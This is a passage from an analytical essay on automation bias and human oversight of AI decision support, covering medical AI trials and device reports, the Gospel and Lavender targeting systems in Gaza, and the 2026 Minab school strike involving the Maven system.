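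Showing doubt about particular answers has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

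It is unclear whether the benchmark figure, the traffic light or both made the difference. The score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so the published average does not show whether physicians rejected more errors. The method may work less well outside the experiment. Researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and the three other models might well detect them, but if several models learned the same mistake from similar training data, they could all give a wrong answer a green light. They would also use the same case description, so they would not be an independent check.

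Forcing people to check has the weakest support of the three. Chanda and colleagues required a rating for every citation but had no comparison group without that requirement. In Skitka's flight experiment, ordering students to verify every instruction barely reduced their errors. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that alert doctors when a search finds little evidence, or that distinguish sources that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject. Either feature would show doctors what to look for, unlike a general order to verify.

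Researchers tested nearly all of these remedies on written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from such cases or from structured tasks rather than live support during a consultation. A doctor with a patient in the room has less time to read citations but can ask the patient another question, so the results could be better or worse than in written cases.

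### Why screening with AI can still improve results

Field results can look much better than those from the planted-error experiments. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

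*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result. Doctors later found cancers that screening had missed in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

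MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it does not show that radiologists resisted the AI's errors. The AI could improve overall results even if radiologists followed many of its mistakes, as long as those mistakes were rare enough.

Jabbour and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how rare biased predictions must be for AI advice to improve accuracy on average. If ordinary predictions add 2.9 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy and biased ones subtract 11.3, the effects cancel out when about 20% of predictions are biased. When half are biased, as in the experiment, average accuracy falls by 4.2 points. When 5% are biased, it rises by about 2.2 points. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30% of their later suggestions, and the Pakistani trial had them in half of its cases, because studying rare errors would have required far more doctors or cases.

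This calculation assumes that each error does the same harm however rare it is. Rare errors may each do more harm, since people check less after a long run of correct outputs. The average also doesn't show who is harmed. A model that wrongly diagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 could improve a hospital's overall results while making them worse for its oldest patients.

### What a hospital learns after a wrong output

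Researchers who plant wrong advice in an experiment know which advice was wrong, but a hospital has to discover the error, sometimes years later, and then establish whether the AI contributed. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. In 108 of them (25.2%), the problem was potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

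Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found similar gaps in 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. The reports also omitted whether the reporter was a health professional in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These details matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

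Even a complete report may give the wrong cause. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The report classified this as an injury, but the manufacturer investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software. The manufacturer may well have been right, but such reports get very little oversight, and outsiders mostly have to trust them.

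Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found FDA reports of at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025 in operations that used the TruDi Navigation System. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside patients' heads. Two patients sued, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their strokes. But FDA reports are not meant to determine causes, and Reuters could not say what part, if any, the AI had played.

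Counts of reported problems can therefore mislead. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events, of which 82% involved problems getting data into the AI and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Algorithms may cause few problems, or people may recognise a bad scan more easily than a bad prediction. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a device useless may ignore it and report nothing.

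Devices whose problem reports lack information may be more likely to be recalled. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Of the 18 devices with at least one problem coded as "insufficient information", nine had been recalled, compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjustment for other factors, the risk of recall was about three times as high, but with so few devices the estimate is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.90 to 12.87).

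Some errors would not show up in any single report, however complete. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. The bias in Jabbour and colleagues' model would be just as hard to see in one case, because a false diagnosis of pneumonia in an 82-year-old would look like an ordinary mistake. The hospital could discover the pattern only by comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses across many patients of different ages.

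## AI target recommendations in Gaza

No public record shows how often the software that helps the Israeli military find targets in Gaza is right. Most of what is known about it comes from the military's statements and from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The two accounts differ most on how carefully officers checked the software's recommendations in the weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

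### What the two systems do

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describes both tools more modestly. In an official explanation last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) states that the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that Lavender is "a general-purpose database" about members of armed groups. Under the rules it describes, neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine each suggestion independently, and an intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike.

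In December 2024, The Washington Post published a more detailed account, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. Lavender scores how likely each person is to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of phone number and address.

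*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, explains how such a score could work. The software starts from a small number of confirmed militants and rates everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resemble those cases. The military can then set a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target. A high score therefore means that a person's data resemble those of known militants, which is weaker than evidence that he is one. Rehak draws partly on earlier journalism, so the interview does not independently confirm that reporting.

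The military disputes that such scores exist. In its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the three people who described the scores to The Washington Post. The military's official explanation makes a narrower claim, that the tools do not "autonomously select targets for attack", which would be true even if officers approved every name in seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

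### The disputed figures

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence.

| | Officers quoted in April 2024 | People quoted in December 2024 | Israeli military |
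|---|---|---|---|
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | No total | No figure |
| Errors | About 10%, reportedly in a sample | Inaccuracies in some Arabic-language software | No rate, but the tools reduce errors |
| Time for review | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Three minutes to five hours | No time given |
| Corroboration | Often only that the target was male | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, later one, sometimes none | Independent examination always required |

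Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of seconds-long review were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation, which supports them only in part. The three-minute review it describes is much longer than the 20 seconds reported earlier. But a soldier also told the newspaper that poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, and another person said that at certain times the only required check was whether the target was male. That check could easily take 20 seconds. Review times probably varied between units and from week to week, and neither report gives an average.

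Yuval Abraham returned to the subject in September 2026 with the documentary *‘NAZA’*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that the film is about orders and policies rather than deviations from them. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. Three weeks later it was calling them junior intelligence personnel (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026). The military also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). The Guardian, which co-produced the film, replied that the word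 "junior" was false and that its investigation rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources (Maariv, *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*). Such documents could settle more of the dispute than anonymous testimony can, if outsiders are able to read them.

### If the figures were right

If Lavender marked 37,000 people with a 10% error rate, it wrongly marked about 3,700. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The review would take 1,850 hours at three minutes a name and 185,000 hours at five hours a name.

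The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and only reviewed Lavender's list, they would finish in about two hours at 20 seconds a name, in less than a day at three minutes, and in about 77 days at five hours. The same soldiers also had to vet the Gospel's recommendations, so the real times would be longer. Even so, a shortage of staff does little to justify a 20-second review, though it could explain why the military did not spend hours on every name.

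The 3,700 is not a count of deaths. An officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* gave 37,000 as the peak number of potential targets, which does not show how many of them the military attacked. The error rate also depends on the threshold and on the definition of an error, which for the officers included some people with a loose connection to militants and others with none.

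### Errors that a short review would miss

Checking that a target is male catches only one kind of error, a woman on the list. It misses a civilian man whose data resembles a militant's. For example, civilians who flee their homes in a war may change addresses and phones often, and both changes could raise their scores. An officer who sees only a name and a score cannot tell that this has happened.

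The software let analysts open the information behind a prediction. With more time, an analyst who did so might find that the software had misread a message. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and according to The Washington Post the system could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst with good Arabic might be able to, but the intelligence unit that developed these tools had cut its Arabic specialists while it hired engineers.

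Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming whether the people on the list were still active militants. That takes an independent check, because rereading the same messages won't reveal that the intelligence is out of date. The military had required something close to this before the war, when two pieces of human-derived intelligence had to support a prediction from Lavender. It reduced the requirement to one piece at the start of the war. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half", one person told the newspaper, adding that this was acceptable in wartime but that they sometimes then "cut all the work".

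Senior commanders could not make up for a weak review, because their reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. Commanders cannot calibrate their trust in the software this way, because they cannot learn how often it is right without knowing which recommendations came from it.

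Correctly identifying a target also does not show who else is in the building. One soldier's unit had to estimate this for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its software counted the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that estimate by the district's usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. A district's average can also be wrong for a single building. If 200 of 1,000 residents remained and all were sheltering in two buildings, the rate would be 20% and those two buildings would also be green, so an officer who looked only at the colour would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

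### Personal bias, ordered reliance and low thresholds

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a man whom Lavender has wrongly marked. The officer may have trusted the score too much, or may have had orders to accept it. Commanders may also have set the threshold so low that they expected many such mistakes. The strike would look the same in each case, but each explanation would require different evidence and a different remedy.

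| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Officers were free to check and had time, but approved wrong targets despite contrary evidence within reach | Train officers in how the system fails, and make contrary evidence easier to see |
| Ordered reliance | Orders, quotas or changes in procedure, followed by faster approvals across whole units | Withdraw the order and hold its author responsible |
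| Low threshold | The threshold on each date, the expected error rate, and the name of whoever accepted it | Raise the threshold or restrict who may be a target |

To show automation bias, investigators would need records of which files each officer opened and for how long. The military could get better evidence by planting errors, as researchers did with doctors, without carrying out any strikes. The published testimony is much weaker evidence. One officer told the Guardian that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." This may describe trust in the software, or relief at not having to make the choice. Another officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An officer with automation bias could have said this, but so could one who distrusted Lavender and had been told to accept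 its list.

The testimony suggests that officers relied on the lists more because they were ordered to than because they trusted them. Abraham's sources described a general approval to adopt the lists, and others recalled superiors shouting at them to produce more targets. The military's published procedures forbid reliance on either tool alone, so an order to accept Lavender's list would have broken or suspended them. The orders issued in October 2023 would be better evidence on this point than further interviews about what officers felt.

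Kahn and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the threshold, doesn't rule out a hasty review, because commanders who accept a given error rate may see little reason to spend time on each name. An acceptable average error rate also doesn't show how many errors commanders add by lowering the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high threshold produces 10,000 names, 3% of them wrong, and a lower one produces 37,000, 10% of them wrong. The number of wrong names rises from 300 to 3,700. Of the 27,000 names added, 3,400 are wrong, or about one in eight.

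Better software would not necessarily reduce these errors. If commanders accept a 10% error rate, they can respond to more accurate software by adding names until the rate is back at 10%. Only a decision about how much risk to accept would prevent this, and that decision belongs to commanders, their lawyers and the government.

### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky bases his warning about the volume of targets on a legal argument he developed with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids some attacks and permits others, but it does not require an army to attack every lawful target. An army that finds targets faster can therefore cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

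Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023, the military had announced attacks on 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. At the rate Kohavi gave, the software would have produced only about 3,500 targets in the first 35 days of the war. The rest must have come from targets the military already had, from a faster wartime rate or from other methods, so the total does not measure what AI contributed.

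The number of bystander deaths that commanders accept may also matter far more than the error rate. The Washington Post, citing the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, reported a limit of about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The military denies using such categories and says it assesses each strike individually. If 1,000 strikes each killed the intended target and 15 bystanders, and 10% of the targets were civilians marked by mistake, the strikes would kill 15,100 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 1,600 civilians, but the other 900 strikes would still kill 13,500. The lawfulness of such strikes is a separate dispute, since the law forbids harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

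Ben Daniel also emphasises scale, but he does not assume that the strikes were lawful. He argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing, and that AI supplied the means and made the killing look like thousands of separate, defensible decisions. His main evidence that targets were scarce is an exchange reported in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. This suggests that the supply of targets limited the bombing. But Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings, which suggests that the government might have wanted similar destruction without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without these systems would destroy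 much less in a war of such hostility.

He and Shany propose stricter limits on harm to civilians when software has helped find the target. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would restrain even an army whose officers checked every recommendation perfectly. But states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and a fixed number could encourage the defending side to place more fighters among civilians.

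## The Minab school strike and the Maven system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources and can recommend targets. Outsiders can see that the building in Minab was a school, whereas they cannot check whether Lavender was right about a given man in Gaza. They still don't know exactly why the US military took the school for a military site, or how much Maven contributed to the mistake.

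### The strike and its victims

The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and some pupils were children of officers who worked there. According to a reconstruction by AP, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to collect their children. Many parents were still on their way when the missiles struck. In testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks conflicts, a teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent Guard compound. This makes a stray missile unlikely, and the planners had probably marked the school as another building on the base.

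A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars reached the same number by identifying the dead by name. It lists 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults, most of them school staff.

Other counts differ. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths, including 120 pupils and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the names on the prosecutor's list. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 deaths, and some Western accounts still use that figure or a higher one. Many bodies were so badly damaged that doctors needed DNA tests to identify them, which may explain part of the difference.

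### What Maven and Claude do

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir became its main partner after Google withdrew, and now supplies the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how the system puts intelligence from many sources on one map. The version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures with a yellow box. A user can then use the same program to select a target, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects.

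In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing and doesn't include a rate of wrong targets.

Image-recognition models have to identify an object such as a missile launcher on a road, but the military already had a classification on file for the compound in Minab, which was a fixed site. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for Semafor, reports that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. But Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, and a suggestion based on an incorrect classification will be wrong even if every model works perfectly.

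Anthropic's language model Claude provided Maven's text functions. CSIS reports that it had powered all of the system's language-model tools up to that point. Analysts can use such tools to ask questions in ordinary language and work with documents they upload. Albergotti describes Claude's part as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger part, saying Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven as a whole helped to strike the same number of targets, so Claude may have been credited with the whole platform's output. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets.

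Nobody has published a record of any question that an analyst asked Claude about Minab. After a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, which may make such a record harder to interpret. To test whether Claude had produced a misleading summary, investigators would need the same version of the model and the documents it had received.

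### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. Bloomberg found that the building work had finished by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which describes Bloomberg's findings.

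The military's target database still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

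In 2019 one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. An American official told AP that this analyst had identified the building as a school, but that too few intelligence and military staff learned of it. American intelligence therefore had the correct identification for about seven years. A more accurate image-recognition model would not have helped much, because a person had already recognised the school.

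Old pictures can't fully explain the error either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the playground markings were already there. Perhaps the planners' images were too poor to show these details, or perhaps nobody compared them with the database entry. Albergotti's sources point to the second possibility, saying that reviewers who did not compare newer pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

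### Warnings, a recommendation and an approval

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab also reports that analysts could not update all of the information before the strikes began. In the first account, officials chose not to check, while in the second, analysts ran out of time. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the same CNN investigation as being about a delayed review, which could fit either account.

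An alert that an entry is old may also be too common to be useful. The Decoder reports that in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. If, to use invented figures, 600 of 1,000 Iranian targets carried an alert and six of the 600 were wrong, staff would have had to recheck 100 entries for each error, and people who get 99 false alarms for every true one tend to stop looking. But the rechecking need not have taken long. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. At ten minutes per search, ten analysts could have checked all 600 entries in ten hours. They would probably have caught the error about the school, though not every error.

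Maven then recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Albergotti's sources said that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Both accounts could be right, since Maven could have taken the site from the old list and recommended it for the first day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

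A recommendation of this kind can make weak evidence look stronger. An officer who knows that Maven combines well over 100 sources may assume that several of them support the recommendation. For Minab, the recommendation may have rested on a single database entry. If so, only an independent check could have revealed the mistake, as with the clinic listed as a barracks.

Civilian-harm specialists might have made such a check, but none reviewed the site before the strike. According to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut a Pentagon office updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites the military must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that the cuts stopped this work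 and that staff had long known the lists were out of date.

A specialist might also have missed the school, as other reviewers had. But the specialists' job was to ask whether civilians might be in or near a building, while target developers were looking for military sites. A search for schools around the base would not have depended on the faulty entry. Even before the cuts, though, the out-of-date lists weakened this check.

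People also had to approve the target. Former military leaders told Albergotti that, for a fixed target, military lawyers usually scrutinise the target list and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An optional further step, called target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom vetted the target.

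David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is very likely true, given the procedure, but it doesn't establish what the person saw on the screen, how long he or she looked at it, or whether anyone had mentioned that the file was old.

### Was the software to blame?

Critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike, and widespread early reports gave a chatbot like Claude a decisive role, according to heise online. Later reports blamed people, and on 11 March The New York Times attributed the strike to a US military targeting mistake, according to AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026). A week later Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software could have compared the satellite images or searched the internet. Software could have done this, but the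 United States was already using Maven, and either nobody had set it up to make such a comparison or it failed to help. Albergotti's sources also mostly described how the military normally handles fixed targets, and they could not say which steps it took for Minab.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials involved in it. According to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, the officials described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence by itself. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the officials' account. His newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, and his own text lists old intelligence and staff cuts alongside Maven. Outlook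 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) names AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause. This differs slightly from naming overreliance, because people can rely too much on a system that works as intended.

If staff failed to check the site because Maven raised no alarm, they made an omission error, which is less familiar than the error of obeying a machine. The Centcom staff may never have considered whether Maven was right about Minab. They seem to have believed that Maven was doing the check, so nobody else needed to, much as the students in Skitka's experiment stopped watching their gauges once a computer was monitoring the gauges too.

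Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The first statement may correctly describe its contract. If so, blame would depend partly on why Centcom's staff expected Maven to catch old data. If training or sales material gave them that expectation, Palantir or the Pentagon's trainers would share the blame, even if the software worked as specified. If staff simply assumed it, the fault would lie more with Centcom.

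According to Erfan, Palantir later gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. A company has good commercial reasons to add such a function after a disaster, so adding it is not an admission of fault. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that civilian protection has since become a focus of the company's message in Washington. The new function does suggest that such a check was technically feasible. It will also give staff a much better reason to expect Maven to catch outdated entries, so they may check less themselves. Nobody has published how many of these entries it finds.

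### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Analysts could have left the entry uncorrected, some officials could have ignored alerts about old data, and others could have assumed that Maven would catch whatever mattered. Palantir could also be right that its software did what the contract required.

The accounts by CNN and Bloomberg are the hardest to reconcile. CNN's sources said the platform did warn people about outdated intelligence, while Bloomberg's said staff had wrongly expected Maven to do so. The platform CNN described may have been a different program. Or the alerts may have been general reminders that an entry was old, while staff expected Maven to find a specific contradiction, such as a football pitch at a naval facility. One group of sources may also be mistaken or protecting itself.

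| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts failed to correct the record | The entry's editing history, and proof that the 2019 note stayed in the unlinked tool | A message showing that planners had received the note |
| Officials bypassed warnings | An alert on the Minab entry, and a log of who dismissed it and when | No alert on that entry |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch old data | Messages or training material from before the strike that show this expectation | Records of staff checking the site in another way |
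| Maven worked as designed | A contract and specification without any check for old data | A specified check that failed to run |

Investigators would also need a list of the sources Maven could search. If the tool with the 2019 note was among them, Maven had access to the correct answer but did not flag it. If not, Maven could have found the error only by comparing images or searching public information. The Decoder says the tool had no link to the target database, but does not say whether it was linked to Maven.

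The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story because every detailed account includes it, though the reporters may have spoken to some of the same officials, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The evidence that staff relied too much on Maven comes from people involved in the inquiry, who were in a good position to know, but the public has it only through anonymous quotes. The same is true of the ignored warnings. An official would have a reason to stress the software's role if they wanted to defend Centcom, or the staff cuts if they had opposed them.

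It is also hard to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The wrong entry would still have been in the database, but CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before the system existed. If Centcom had been able to strike only about 100, it might have left the Minab compound for a later day or examined it more closely, or it might just as easily have struck the compound first. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. But the building had been on a list for years, so the military could have reviewed it long before the war began.

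### An inquiry without public findings

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Torpey. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because it was "obviously old info". The military began a formal inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was also investigating whether Maven had played a role.

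More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about the use of AI in the strikes. By the summer, AP reported that investigators had finished much of their work and that Centcom was reviewing the findings. Centcom had planned the strike and commissioned the inquiry, so its review was not an outside check. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, said Congress had not received enough information. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

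Hegseth said only that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said he had not read it and added, "I don't think it was us". In September officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The findings remained unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

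The Pentagon has disclosed its findings faster in the past. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, and it published its inquiry into Iran Air Flight 655 in the same year the plane was shot down. There may be legitimate reasons for the delay this time, since the fighting has continued and the report may describe intelligence sources that Iran could exploit. But newspapers have already published different accounts of the central facts about the database, the alerts and the approval. Nobody outside the government can verify these accounts, so the secrecy now mainly prevents people from finding out which is right.

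The delay also affects Maven's users, whom CSIS estimates at roughly 80,000. If the inquiry did find that Centcom's staff expected Maven to catch old data, users elsewhere may believe the same thing, and they need to know whether it is true. The Pentagon may have told them privately. An analyst who has only read the news, however, knows that Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data but has since added a check on it, and that officials blame over-reliance on the system. It would be hard to judge from this how much to trust Maven.

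### Better links and better questions

Some targeting experts want to prevent another strike like Minab by linking the military's databases and adding more AI. According to The Decoder, one proposal is to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This check is promising because public maps do not depend on the military's own database entry. It would work less well for places that public maps cover badly, and it would add to the alerts staff already have. According to CNN's sources, officials were able to proceed despite the existing alerts. A useful alert should therefore give the specific conflict ("a school is listed at this address") and require an answer before anyone can approve the target.

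The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. But the Minab recommendation may not have looked suspicious, because a building on a Guard base, listed as a military facility, was a plausible target. Analysts would have needed a rule to check every old entry, suspicious or not.

Such a rule needs people to carry it out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. Even before the software arrived, the military may therefore have lacked some of the experts whose work Maven was supposed to speed up.

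### Checking results afterwards

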